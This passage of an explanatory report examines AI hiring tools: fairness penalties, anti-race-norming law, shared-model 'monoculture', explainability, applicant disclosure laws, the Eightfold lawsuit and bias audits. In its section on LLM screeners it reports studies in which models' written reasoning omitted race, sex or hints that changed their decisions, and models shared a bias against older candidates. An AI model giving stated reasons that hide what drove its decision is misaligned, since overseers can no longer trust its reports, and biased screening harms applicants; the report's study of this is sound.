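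The penalty also creates predictive bias. Black instructors' ratings averaged 0.44 standard deviations below white instructors'. With β at 100, the scores no longer reflected this difference, so they overpredicted Black instructors' ratings by 0.42 standard deviations relative to white instructors'. The penalty corrected an error if the ratings were biased, but introduced one if they were accurate. Rottman and colleagues say the same, and conclude that whether to use either method depends partly on the source of the gap, which the data can't establish.

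### Who pays for a smaller gap

Zhang and colleagues proved that this side effect is unavoidable under ideal conditions, with plenty of data and a model flexible enough to make the best possible predictions. If such a tool has to meet a minimum impact ratio without seeing anyone's race, the best it can do is rank applicants by

expected performance + λ × (probability that the applicant belongs to the minority group),

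where the tool estimates the probability from the rest of the application, and λ is larger when the required ratio is stricter. In effect, applicants get a bonus for resembling members of the minority group. The only exceptions are when the ordinary tool already meets the requirement, so that λ is zero, or when the application reveals nothing about group membership.

The bonus can harm some of the people it is supposed to help. Suppose λ is 10, and two members of the minority group have expected performances of 78 and 72. The first candidate's application looks typical of the majority, so the tool estimates a 10% probability that this candidate belongs to the minority. For the second candidate, the estimate is 80%. Their bonuses are 1 and 8, which bring their totals to 79 and 80, so the candidate with the lower expected performance ranks higher.

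Zhang and colleagues simulated hiring with five common predictors, including mental ability tests and structured interviews. They found statistically significant predictive bias in 90% of 4,320 runs, which suggests that such bias could be common. In one set of simulations, raising the required impact ratio from 0.3 to 0.7 reduced validity from 0.48 to 0.37. At a ratio of 0.7, more than 20% of the minority candidates whom an ordinary tool would have selected lost their places. Predictive bias also appeared, in milder form, in real test results from a Fortune 500 company.

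Validity fell much more than in Rottman and colleagues' study, probably because a model with five predictors offers far fewer ways to replace a predictor that widens the gap. The proof also does not contradict the case for less discriminatory alternatives, because it applies to a tool that already makes the best possible predictions, and real tools fall well short of that.

### Adjusting the final score

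The most direct remedy is to leave the model unchanged and set a different cut-off score for each group. If group B's average score is half a standard deviation below group A's, the employer can advance half of each group by setting B's cut-off half a standard deviation lower. Computer scientists have also used separate cut-offs to equalise error rates. The method is simple and requires access only to the scores.

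In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust scores on employment tests, use different cut-offs or "otherwise alter the results" on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Congress was responding to a practice known as race norming. In the 1980s the US Employment Service reported aptitude scores as percentiles within the applicant's own racial group, so a Black and a white applicant with the same number of correct answers got different results. The objection to race norming is that it treats individuals unequally, even when its purpose is to make outcomes more equal.

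An employer may still change how it uses scores if the change is the same for everyone. It can lower the cut-off for all applicants, or use banding, which treats all scores within a range as equal. Rottman and colleagues note that banding is more controversial among psychologists.

### Does the ban cover training?

It is less clear whether the ban covers methods that use race or sex only while the tool is being built. Rottman and colleagues say it does not, because the finished model never receives an applicant's group and applies the same weights to everyone. They think standardising the data separately for men and women would be unlawful, but using a penalty during training would not. Zhang and colleagues point out that psychologists have long done something similar by hand, checking a new test for gaps between groups and then dropping or reweighting parts of it before any applicant takes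 it.

Zhang and colleagues' own proof can support the opposing argument. If the best way to meet a required ratio is to add a bonus for probably belonging to a minority group, the tool is adjusting scores by race, using a slightly inaccurate measure of race. A rejected applicant could argue that Congress banned this when it prohibited altering results in other ways. The Justice Department's June 2026 opinion also lends support to this argument, because it treats changing a neutral practice to alter the racial balance as intentional discrimination.

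The wording of the Act fits Rottman and colleagues' view better, because a test that nobody has taken yet has no results to alter. The Supreme Court made a similar distinction in *Ricci* between designing a test and discarding its results. But the Act predates these methods, and that defence is stronger for some of them than for others. An employer that drops a predictor that does little to predict performance can justify the decision without mentioning race, but one that raises β until the gap disappears, and accepts worse predictions, can't easily do so. Scoring new job-related information, as the Air Force study did, avoids the problem because it requires no data on race during training.

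## When many employers use the same model

If one employer wrongly rejects an applicant, the applicant can usually apply to another. This helps less if the second employer uses the same selection tool, which may well repeat the mistake. Researchers call this situation algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with farms that grow a single crop and can lose all of it to one disease.

The tool in the example with 1,000 applicants rejected 160 of the 400 people labelled able, or 40%. Suppose an able person applies to ten employers, and each employer's tool rejects 40% of able applicants. If the tools err independently, the chance that all ten reject this person is 0.4¹⁰, or about 1 in 10,000. If all ten employers use the same tool with the same cut-off, the chance is 40%. Able applicants pass an average of six screens out of ten in both cases, but with a shared tool 60% of them pass every screen and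 40% pass none.

If m of the ten employers share a tool and the others have independent ones, the chance of ten rejections is 0.4^(11 − m).

| Employers sharing a tool | Chance that all ten reject an able applicant |
|---|---|
| None | 0.01% |
| 3 | 0.07% |
| 5 | 0.4% |
| 9 | 16% |
| 10 | 40% |

The harm therefore stays small until a tool covers most of the employers a person might apply to. But separate tools can also make similar mistakes. Suppose half of the able applicants have a 20% chance of rejection by each tool, and the other half have a 60% chance. The average rejection rate is still 40%, but the chance that ten tools all reject an able applicant is 0.3%, about 29 times higher than with independent errors. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) proposes that tools will produce more uniform outcomes if they share components, such as training data.

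*Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) points out that employers share tools mainly because few can afford to build their own. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 60% of the Fortune 100 used HireVue by May 2023. But two customers of one vendor don't necessarily use the same model.

### When an arbitrary rejection becomes a wrong

Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, ask whether a rejection for no good reason wrongs the applicant. In one of their examples, the few graduates of a certain college in the training data all happened to be bad employees, so the tool rejects everyone who went there. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

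1. A rejection is arbitrary if the evidence suggests that the employer's method serves its own aims badly. A single mistake doesn't make a method arbitrary, because even the best one makes some.
2. Employers have certain duties to applicants, such as not rejecting them because of their race. They have no duty to applicants to pursue their own interests efficiently.
3. One employer's arbitrary rejection therefore wrongs nobody, unless it also breaks some other duty, such as a promise to use the advertised criteria.
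4. If many employers use the same tool, or tools trained on similar data, the same people lose a large share of their opportunities.
5. Exclusion on that scale, in something as important as work, is a serious harm that requires a justification.
6. An arbitrary tool has no justification, because it doesn't even help the employers.

Creel and Hellman conclude that such exclusion is morally objectionable even if no single rejection would be objectionable on its own. The excluded people need not belong to a protected group, so a tool can pass every test of group fairness and still cause this harm. A tool's accuracy provides some justification, but they doubt that it is enough when the exclusion is severe.

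One objection to the third premise is that employers should treat like cases alike, and an arbitrary tool separates equally good applicants. Creel and Hellman answer that people are alike only relative to a purpose, which here is finding good workers. A tool that separates equally good workers is bad at its purpose, but under the second premise, applicants can't complain about that. This answer will not persuade anyone who thinks that employers owe a competent assessment to people who spent hours on an application. Such a person would reject the second premise and object to even one arbitrary rejection.

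The fifth premise is more widely acceptable, though Creel and Hellman support it mostly by appealing to existing moral theories. The argument also does not settle who has to provide the justification, since no single employer shuts anyone out of the whole market. To address the sharing itself, they favour laws against one company's algorithm dominating a sector and recommend adding randomness to the tools.

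Suppose two models are equally accurate, but one wrongly rejects Alice and the other wrongly rejects Juan. If ten employers all use the first model, all ten reject Alice. If each employer instead picks one of the two models at random for each decision, the chance that all ten reject her is 1 in 1,024. The employers lose no accuracy, because the models are equally good. However, randomising doesn't help a qualified applicant whom both models reject.

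### If the number of jobs is fixed

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, think the worry about exclusion is mistaken. The calculation with ten employers assumes that every tool has a fixed pass mark. But if ten employers have one job each and share a ranking, they can't all hire the top candidate, so the second employer hires the runner-up, and so on. Ten people get jobs whether or not the employers share a ranking, so sharing changes who is left out but not how many.

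This is a good answer to the claim that shared tools cause unemployment, but a weaker one to Creel and Hellman, who object to the same people repeatedly losing out. Hedden and Raghavan reply that any decent tool will respond to new qualifications and recent job performance, so its rankings will change over time. But people whom the tool keeps out of work have no recent performance to show, and because of selective labels, there is no data to show that the tool was wrong about them.

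Hedden and Raghavan do accept a related criticism, that employers who share a tool may explore too little. In their simulations, employers with separate tools learned more about which candidates were good than those sharing one tool of similar quality. A shared tool that pooled all the separate tools' information led to better hiring than either arrangement, though they admit that building one may be impractical.

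They also argue that human recruiters make similar mistakes to one another, such as underrating people with foreign accents, so their decisions are not independent. They add that bias in a single tool may be easier to find and correct than bias spread over hundreds of recruiters.

### How a better tool can leave employers worse off

Sharing a model can also harm the employers. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Kleinberg and Raghavan studied two employers who each hire one person, in random order, from the same candidates. Each employer can rely on its own recruiters or on an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both employers the same ranking.

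In a simplified version of the problem, one candidate is outstanding and the rest are equally good. An employer's recruiters rank her first 60% of the time and last otherwise. The algorithm ranks her first 80% of the time. The table shows an employer's chance of hiring her.

| | Rival uses its recruiters | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Uses its own recruiters | 42% | 36% |
| Uses the algorithm | 56% | 40% |

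An employer is better off using the algorithm whatever its rival does. But when both use it, each has a 40% chance of hiring the candidate, compared with 42% if both had kept their recruiters. This is because two separate teams of recruiters both miss her only 16% of the time, while the shared algorithm misses her for both employers 20% of the time.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this can happen under fairly general conditions. However accurate recruiters are, there is a more accurate algorithm that both employers will choose even though they would hire better people on average without it. The losses can be small, and in one of their examples with three candidates, the total value of the people hired falls by about 4%. Under one standard model of ranking errors, sharing an algorithm makes no difference.

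For both employers to lose, the algorithm also has to be only moderately better than the recruiters. In the simplified version, it has to find the outstanding candidate between 75% and 84% of the time. Below 75%, an employer whose rival uses the algorithm does better with its own recruiters, and above 84% the extra accuracy makes up for the lost second opinion. The result is a good reason not to assume that a tool that helps one employer will help all of them, but it isn't evidence that today's tools fall in the harmful range.

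### Rejections by one vendor's models

The best real-world evidence comes from Bommasani and colleagues, who obtained data from the vendor pymetrics. Applicants play short pymetrics games that measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. The data cover 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. On average, pymetrics' models did not recommend 41.8% of applications.

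Among people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation, compared with 4% of those who applied to ten. If every position had independently turned down 41.8% of applicants, these figures would have been about 3% and 0.02%. Bommasani and colleagues used a more careful baseline, based on each position's own rejection rate and similar to one that Connor Toups and colleagues used in 2023 for machine-learning systems in general. The actual rate was higher than this baseline for every number of applications. The figure for ten applications is based on only 522 people, about 20 of whom got no recommendation, but more than 35,000 people applied to four positions.

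Few of these applicants were assessed by exactly the same model at two employers. Each model was usually trained to distinguish at least 50 of an employer's own staff from random people in pymetrics' database. But the models used many of the same games, and pymetrics kept each applicant's results for 330 days, so one bad session could count against someone at several employers. This weakens Workday's defence that each customer configures its software, since a tool tailored to each employer can still tend to reject the same people.

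Some of this agreement may be justified. The baseline treats applicants as interchangeable, but if some are weaker candidates for most jobs, good tools should tend to reject the same people. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of ability, so they can't say how many of the repeated rejections were mistakes. They found that repeated rejections were no more common than expected by chance in data from Kline and colleagues' experiment with invented applications. However, those applications were designed to be about equally appealing, so employers had little reason to reject the same ones.

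Bommasani and colleagues used 495 of the models to score 939 applicants, to see whether anyone was unsuitable for every job. Every applicant scored as acceptable on at least 52 of them. But when the simulation limited people to positions that similar applicants had applied for, they needed 25 applications before their chance of getting no recommendation fell below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

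The study assumes that employers rejected everyone whom pymetrics did not recommend. This is plausible for positions that received 2,404 applications on average, but employers used the recommendations in different ways.

### Do different LLMs make the same mistakes?

Employers may face this problem even when they use LLM screeners from different companies, because the models can make similar errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, had 20 LLMs rate 60 résumés for 30 jobs. They counted the difference between a model's rating and a human's as the model's error. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the errors correlated at about 0.65. More accurate models had more similar errors, so the problem may get worse as models improve.

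This correlation is probably too high, because a mistake in the human rating counts as an error for every model at once. Kim and colleagues' simulation of interviews doesn't depend on those ratings. In it, 20 employers hiring for the same job each picked an LLM at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the employers had chosen applicants at random. If all 20 had used the same LLM, the figure would have been 75%. Some of the 20% were surely poor matches for the job, though.

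Sharing a model had some advantages when Kim and colleagues simulated a market in which each employer hires one person. Successful applicants got jobs they liked better when all employers used the same LLM, because the top-ranked applicants had several offers to choose from. Sharing also reduced the advantage of people with time to apply widely. Applicants who sent 30 applications were about twice as likely to get a job as those who sent one, compared with seven times as likely when employers chose their models at random. However, employers hired the best people when each used one of five companies' latest models. In this test, the accuracy of the newer models mattered more than the variety that came from choosing models at random.

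In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) found that the later training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant makes models agree more. They asked ten LLMs to choose between two short candidate profiles for jobs in 76 occupations, and counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine models usually preferred the rival. The exclusion rate was 5.6% before this training and 17.3% after it. If each model's preference had been decided by an independent coin flip, the rate would have been about 1%.

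Most of the increase probably came from the models getting better at recognising relevant skills and experience, which is what an employer wants. But the models also shared a bias against older candidates. The clearest evidence comes from a test in which Bone and colleagues changed only the graduation dates on otherwise identical profiles. After training, the exclusion rate was 20.1% for the older versions and 14.5% for the younger ones. The size of the effect may be different in practice, because the models were all small enough to run on a single chip and an employer would normally give a screener much more information.

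### What limits the harm, and how to measure it

Total exclusion is less likely in real hiring than in the example with ten employers, mainly because many employers don't use these tools. If only about 12% of US organisations screen résumés with AI, as SHRM's surveys suggest, most applicants can find employers that don't, although this is harder for people who want to work at large companies.

Employers that share a tool may also set different cut-offs. If these range from 50 to 80, only applicants who score below 50 will fail everywhere. Someone who scores 55 will still pass, but only at the least selective employers. Differences between jobs help too, since a résumé that is weak for one post may be strong for another. Some LLM screeners produce unstable scores, which also gives applicants an unintended second chance. Later interviews with different managers make final results vary more,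 but they don't help people whom a shared tool has already rejected.

Nobody has yet measured how much exclusion remains in a whole labour market. That would require:

- records that follow the same applicants across employers and vendors;
- the version of the tool and the cut-off that each employer used, and whether recruiters overrode it;
- some independent evidence of ability, such as how well rejected applicants did in similar jobs elsewhere;
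- the results of similar people at employers that don't use the tool.

No single employer has these records, and the workforce data that US companies send to the EEOC each year are totals that can't be linked to individuals. Vendors have much of the information but rarely share it voluntarily, as pymetrics did. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that regulators use their investigative powers to get such data and that legislators consider giving researchers a right of access.

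With access, researchers could study what happens when a vendor replaces a model that many employers share. If the old model was rejecting able people, some applicants whom all the employers had rejected should start getting interviews at several of them at once. The job performance of those hired would show whether the earlier rejections were mistakes.

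## Transparency: what is disclosed, to whom, and what an explanation shows

Applicants usually know even less about a selection tool than researchers do. When lawmakers and vendors promise "transparency", they may mean any of five things:

- Notice. Applicants learn that software will score their applications.
- Data disclosure. They learn what information the tool uses and where it came from.
- The general rule. They learn how the tool turns that information into a score, and what score is enough.
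- The reason for one decision. A rejected applicant learns what led to that rejection.
- Documentation. A regulator, court or auditor gets technical records that applicants never see.

An employer can disclose that it uses a hiring tool without explaining the tool's decisions. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026) describes a Connecticut law that will require employers to tell applicants the tool's trade name and purpose, the categories of data it analyses and the sources of that data. Earlier versions of the bill also required employers to state the main reasons for a rejection, but the legislature dropped that requirement, so rejected applicants may not learn why the tool gave them a low score.

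### Secrecy and complexity

A tool is opaque to anyone who can't find out why it gave a particular score. One cause is secrecy, and Liem, Langer and colleagues (2018) note in *Psychology Meets Machine Learning* that the inner workings of commercial tools may be a business secret. Even a tool that only adds up four numbers is opaque to applicants who aren't told what those numbers are.

The other cause is complexity. *Where's the I-O?* (Gonzalez, Capman and colleagues, 2019) uses "black box" for tools whose predictions are too complex to interpret even when people understand the algorithm well. One of its examples is the random forest, which averages the results of hundreds or thousands of decision trees. Publishing all the trees would end the secrecy, but hardly anyone could follow them, and the same is true of the inner workings of an LLM that anyone can download.

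A complex tool isn't always opaque, however. A single decision tree with 512 end points is too large to take in as a whole, but each applicant's path through it may consist of only nine yes-or-no questions, and the answers fully explain that applicant's result.

### One rejected applicant, two tools

Suppose an employer uses a points table with a pass mark of 60, and an applicant gets this result:

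| Predictor | Rule | This applicant | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting points | 20 for everyone | | 20 |
| Relevant experience | 4 per year | 4 years | 16 |
| Trade certificate | 15 if held | None | 0 |
| Work sample | 3 per mark, out of 10 marks | 7 | 21 |
| Employment gap | −10 if over a year | 14 months | −10 |
| Total | | | 47 |

The applicant is 13 points short. With the certificate she would have scored 62 and passed, but without the employment gap she would have scored 57 and still failed. She can check this herself and challenge the rule, for example by asking why an employment gap should cancel out two and a half years of experience.

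Now suppose a more complex tool also gives her 47, and its pass mark is also 60. Nobody can read the tool's rule, so an analyst changes two facts in her application and scores it again:

| | No gap | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate | 71 | 71 |
| No certificate | 63 | 47 |

There are two common ways to turn such results into an explanation. Feature attribution divides the difference between two scores among the predictors. Compared with someone who has the certificate and no gap, she lost 24 points. If the analyst removes the certificate first, that costs 8 points and the gap then costs 16. If the analyst adds the gap first, it costs nothing and the missing certificate then costs 24. The Shapley method averages over the possible orders:

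certificate: (8 + 24) / 2 = 16

gap: (16 + 0) / 2 = 8

A popular program called SHAP calculates these averages for tools with many predictors. It often has to estimate them, because 20 predictors can be combined in more than a million ways.

A counterfactual explanation instead gives the smallest change that would have altered the result. Here she would have scored 71 with the certificate and 63 without the gap, so either change would have been enough. The attribution obscures this by assigning only 8 points to the gap, fewer than the 13 she needed, although removing the gap alone would have raised her score by 16.

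The number of points attributed to each factor also depends on whom she is compared with. Compared with someone who had neither a certificate nor a gap, she lost all 16 points because of the gap. An employer that has to give only one counterfactual can also choose which one. It could truthfully tell her to get the certificate without mentioning the gap, which may be a proxy for sex or disability. A useful explanation would therefore list several changes, including some that the applicant could not have made.

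Gonzalez and colleagues point out that methods for explaining a model's predictions may show which predictors drive a prediction but not why they do. Such an explanation would not show whether people with gaps in employment really do the job worse.

The points table avoids most of these problems, but it may predict less well. Gonzalez and colleagues report that models that are easier to understand tend to be less accurate. In *Responsible AI in Human Resource Management*, Heidemann (2025) compared several models for predicting which employees of a German federal agency would resign. A random forest was the most accurate, and a single decision tree was the best of the more transparent alternatives. How much accuracy is lost depends on the data. Simulations by Landers and colleagues suggest that an employer with five test scores would lose little by using ordinary regression. But Rottman and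 colleagues' software produced 16,285 predictors from interview transcripts, and nobody could read even a simple weighted sum of that many.

### An LLM's stated reasons

An LLM screener will explain any decision in clear English, but the explanation is more text from the same model, which may produce plausible reasons whether or not they affected the score. If the model gives the score first, the reasons that follow can't have influenced it. Reasoning written before the score can affect it, but may leave out something else that did.

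The best evidence from hiring is Karvonen and Marks's 2025 experiment, in which Claude 4 Sonnet's written reasoning never mentioned race or sex, even where they had changed its decision. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found similar omissions in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. The study shows that even long written reasoning can omit what decided the answer, though both models are now old and the questions were not about hiring.

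Testing a screening tool's stated reason for a rejection is safer than assuming it is true. An employer can do this by changing the fact cited and running the résumé again. If the stated reason is a missing certificate, for example, the employer can add one. If the tool still rejects the résumé, the missing certificate was at most part of the reason. The employer should run each version perhaps 20 times to allow for random variation.

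### Are the tools black boxes?

Campion argues that they are not, and that worries about explaining them "may be exaggerated". The argument has six grounds:

1. Models that combine numbers show how much weight each one carries.
2. People can read the words and phrases that a language tool counts.
3. Even complex models can produce descriptions of the features they score, and programs such as SHAP can display them.
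4. Most tools give scores with labels, such as "communication".
5. Researchers can compare the scores with other measures, such as personality tests.
6. Measures of accuracy also help people understand a tool.

The first two arguments are good ones for many trained tools. One of Koenig and colleagues' models scored a customer-service exercise partly on words such as "apologize", "resolve" and "discount", which makes obvious sense. But Campion also thinks a manager could understand perhaps thousands of such variables in a couple of hours, when two hours would allow only 2.4 seconds for each of 3,000 variables.

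The third is weaker, because an attribution can mislead even about two predictors. Labels are weak evidence of what a score measures, since a builder can call any score "teamwork", and Liff and colleagues' 15 competency scores overlapped heavily. Comparisons with other measures help to show what a score means in general, but not why one person got a low one. Accuracy doesn't explain a score, because a tool that was always right could still be a black box.

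Campion argues more convincingly that an employer can keep an applicant's appearance or college from a tool and then examine what it scored, whereas a recruiter can't forget the appearance of someone they have met and may not know what influenced the decision. Outsiders can also learn a lot about a model by experiment, without looking inside it, as Hoffmann and colleagues did with an LLM's scores for freelancers.

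So Campion is largely right about what the builder of a trained tool can find out with some effort. The claim doesn't hold for applicants, who can't examine the tool or run experiments on it, and it is doubtful for LLM screeners. Campion also concedes that published studies don't always report what their tools measure in terms the public could understand. Explanations may not help employers much either, since Heidemann concludes that they work only when trained people think critically about them.

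### Objections to disclosure

Vendors object that disclosure would give away trade secrets. This is a reasonable worry about disclosing the general rule. The points table has five unknown numbers, the starting points and four weights, so a rival could work them all out from the scores of five well-chosen applications. But telling one applicant what would have changed one result reveals very little, and a court or regulator can examine the full rule in confidence.

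Another objection is that applicants will game a rule once they know it, but whether they can depends on the predictor. An applicant who earns a certificate because it is worth 15 points is better trained, while one who writes longer answers because they score well is no better qualified. Gonzalez and colleagues warn of the second case. Secrecy offers weak protection, since coaching companies and well-connected applicants will learn the rule anyway, and applicants can have an LLM write a long answer without knowing it. Secrecy is justified for test questions and their answers, which would be useless if everyone had them in advance, but an employer can still disclose which skills it tests and how much each one counts.

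The third objection is that the details would be useless to most people, as a list of 16,285 weights certainly would be. This is a good argument for giving applicants short explanations and sending the details to regulators and auditors who can check them, but it doesn't justify giving applicants no reason at all.

### How applicants react

Employers may also fear that telling applicants about a tool will put them off. Gonzalez and colleagues found experimental evidence that the use of AI can provoke adverse reactions. In *Information as a Double-Edged Sword* (2018), Markus Langer, Cornelius König and Andromachi Fitili gave some participants more detail than others about an automated interview. The extra detail made the process seem more open, which improved participants' view of the employer, but it also had a separate negative effect on the employer's appeal. Participants in such experiments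 judge an imaginary job, so they have little at stake.

Field experiments with real applicants are more informative. Mallory Avery, Andreas Leibbrandt and Joseph Vecci ran one on recruitment for technology jobs, reported in *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?* (2023). When applicants knew that AI would assess them, the gap between men's and women's application completion rates shrank. A survey suggested that women expected less bias from AI than from people. Disclosing the use of AI can therefore attract some of the people employers might worry about losing, whether or not the tool deserves their trust.

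Telling applicants that AI will assess them can also change how they behave. Jonas Goergen, Emanuel de Bellis and Anne-Kathrin Klesse report 12 studies with more than 13,000 participants in *AI Assessment Changes Human Behavior* (2025). People who thought AI was assessing them presented themselves as more analytical and played down their intuition and emotions. This is a problem for an employer that wants warm, intuitive staff. It may also make a tool less accurate if the people in its training data thought a human would judge their answers. The remedy is to retest the tool with applicants who know it is being used, since hiding it would be unlawful in a growing number of places.

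These studies mainly cover what people know beforehand. There is less evidence on whether giving real applicants a specific reason for their rejection leads them to improve, complain or apply again. Campion also lists as open questions why some applicants opt out of machine scoring and whether opting out helps them.

### What applicants can demand in December 2026

Many of the new rights have not yet taken effect.

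| Rule | What it gives applicants | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | A copy of their data and, for automated decisions, an explanation | May 2018 |
| New York City | Notice, including the type of data collected | July 2023 |
| Illinois | Notice that the employer uses AI | 1 January 2026 |
| California | Notice, and access to the logic and the result | 1 January 2027 |
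| Colorado | Notice, and disclosures after a decision | 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit delays it |
| Connecticut | Notice, including the data used and its sources | 1 October 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Notice, and an explanation of the tool's role | 2 December 2027 |

The GDPR is the strongest of the disclosure laws already in force. Article 15 lets anyone ask an organisation for a copy of the personal data it holds about them, which would normally include a selection tool's score. If the decision was automated, the person can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

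The EU Court of Justice explained what that phrase requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile-phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. It suggested that a company might satisfy the rule by telling people how far a change in their data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's.

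The main difficulty for applicants is showing that the decision was automated. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it. The case concerned credit, but the same article of the GDPR covers hiring. A manager who glances at the candidates the software has marked red before rejecting them may well be drawing strongly on the score. A rejected applicant in the EU can therefore ask what the score was, whether software produced it and what would have changed the result. The ruling doesn't bind British courts, though they may take it into account.

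The EU AI Act treats software that filters applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Vendors will have to keep technical documentation and give employers instructions for using the tool, and employers will have to tell applicants that they use it. People significantly affected by a decision will be able to ask for an explanation of the tool's role and the main elements of the decision. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator, gives the new date as 2 December 2027. The right to an explanation will probably be of little use before then, because it covers only high-risk systems. The act also bans software that infers emotions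 in the workplace. This ban has applied since February 2025, and the European Commission reads it as covering recruitment.

Among the U.S. states in the table, Illinois has the broadest notice rule already in force, but employers don't know exactly what to put in a notice. Washington Legal Foundation reports that the state had postponed its detailed rules as of 16 June. The law also refers to notifying "employees", so its protection for applicants is less clear than it should be. Applicants who record a video interview have firmer rights under an older Illinois law. According to Campion, the employer must tell them that it uses machine learning and what the tool measures, and get their consent.

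California's privacy agency has written more detailed rules that will give applicants access to information about a tool's logic and how the employer used its output, though employers can withhold trade secrets. The rules apply only to larger businesses and others subject to the state's privacy law, and only to tools that replace or substantially replace human decisions. An employer whose recruiters properly review each score can therefore avoid them. Separate civil-rights rules, in force since October 2025, require employers to keep data from automated hiring systems for four years, which helps applicants who later sue.

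Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law before most of the old law's duties took effect. The company xAI had challenged the old law in court with the support of the US Justice Department, and a judge suspended its enforcement in April 2026, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) reports that the new law covers tools that "materially influence" important decisions and that xAI's suit could still delay it. National Law Review notes that the new law drops the old one's most demanding duties but gives job applicants rights that the state's privacy law denies them. The state will settle important details in later rules, according to Seyfarth's *Colorado Enacts Artificial Intelligence Replacement Law* (2026).

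### The Eightfold suit

Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued the vendor Eightfold in a California court on 20 January 2026, arguing that American applicants have had much stronger rights since 1970. Former EEOC chair Jenny Yang is one of their lawyers. According to National Law Review, they claim that the algorithm "existed in secret", not that it was biased.

The complaint, *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc*, relies on the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) and similar California laws. It alleges that Eightfold gathers information that applicants never supplied, such as social media profiles, location data and internet activity, and scores them from 0 to 5 on their "likelihood of success". The plaintiffs argue as follows:

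1. Under the FCRA, a consumer report includes any communication by a consumer reporting agency about a person's "character, general reputation, personal characteristics, or mode of living" that is meant to help decide whether to employ them.
2. A consumer reporting agency is a business that regularly assembles or evaluates information about people in order to supply such reports to others.
3. Eightfold evaluates applicants and supplies the results to employers for a fee.
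4. Eightfold is therefore a consumer reporting agency, and applicants are entitled to see its reports and dispute mistakes.

Eightfold denies the third step. In its April motion to dismiss, it says that it makes software for employers' internal use (MLex, *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case*, 2026). It also argues that it neither compiles dossiers from outside sources nor sells reports (MLex, *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case*, 2026).

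If Eightfold looked up the plaintiffs online and added what it found, it acted much like a background-check company, but if it scored only the information that they and the employer supplied, it looks more like a maker of office software. The complaint quotes Eightfold's claim to have data on more than a billion people. That claim may describe its training data, so it doesn't prove that the company collected anything extra about the two plaintiffs.

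Using other people's data to train a tool is an intermediate case. In 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said this could make a company a consumer reporting agency. FindLaw reports that the Trump administration withdrew the guidance in May 2025, but Fox Rothschild's *When AI Meets the FCRA* (2026) points out that the statute has not changed.

TechTarget's opinion piece *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026) argues that legislators should settle the matter and that courts should not stretch an old consumer law, the FCRA. However, the complaint quotes a warning from the 1970 debates that computers could reduce a person to impersonal "blips" in "a stolid and unthinking machine", so automated judgments were at least among Congress's concerns. The better objection is that the law's remedies don't quite fit, because applicants could correct a wrong job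 title in a report, but it is hard to see how they would dispute a prediction that they are unlikely to succeed.

If the plaintiffs win, employers would have to get applicants' permission before obtaining such a report, and give them a copy before rejecting them because of it. Applicants would learn about the tool, the data and probably the score, but not necessarily how the tool calculated it. The case has moved to the federal court for the Northern District of California, according to Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026). Eightfold filed its last known brief on the motion to dismiss in July, and the court does not appear to have ruled on the motion.

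## Bias audits: what they measure and what they have found

Vendors often tell employers that a tool has passed a bias audit, a structured examination for unfair treatment or outcomes. How much this is worth depends on who did the audit and what they could see:

- The vendor can see everything, including the model and every applicant's score. But it has the most to lose from a bad result and can often keep it private.
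- A paid auditor sees what the client hands over and answers the questions in the contract.
- A regulator can demand records, but it needs staff who know what to ask for and how to read it.
- Outsiders can submit invented applications, as in a name-swap test. They need nobody's permission, but they can't see how real applicants fare.

### The pymetrics and HireVue audits

Pymetrics was an early example of a vendor that let outsiders examine its code. It told customers that it checked each model against the four-fifths rule before use and retrained any that failed. Wilson, Mislove and colleagues tested this claim in summer 2020 and reported the work in *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*. According to *Algorithm Audits*, a summary of the project, they mainly asked whether the source code applied the rule as the company's documents described.

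The company pymetrics paid for the audit of its system, which covered seven models. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) reports that pymetrics staff introduced the auditors to the system and helped with the code, but took no direct part in the evaluation. The auditors concluded that pymetrics "passed the audit", subject to stated limitations. The published account, *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, has eight authors, four of whom worked for pymetrics.

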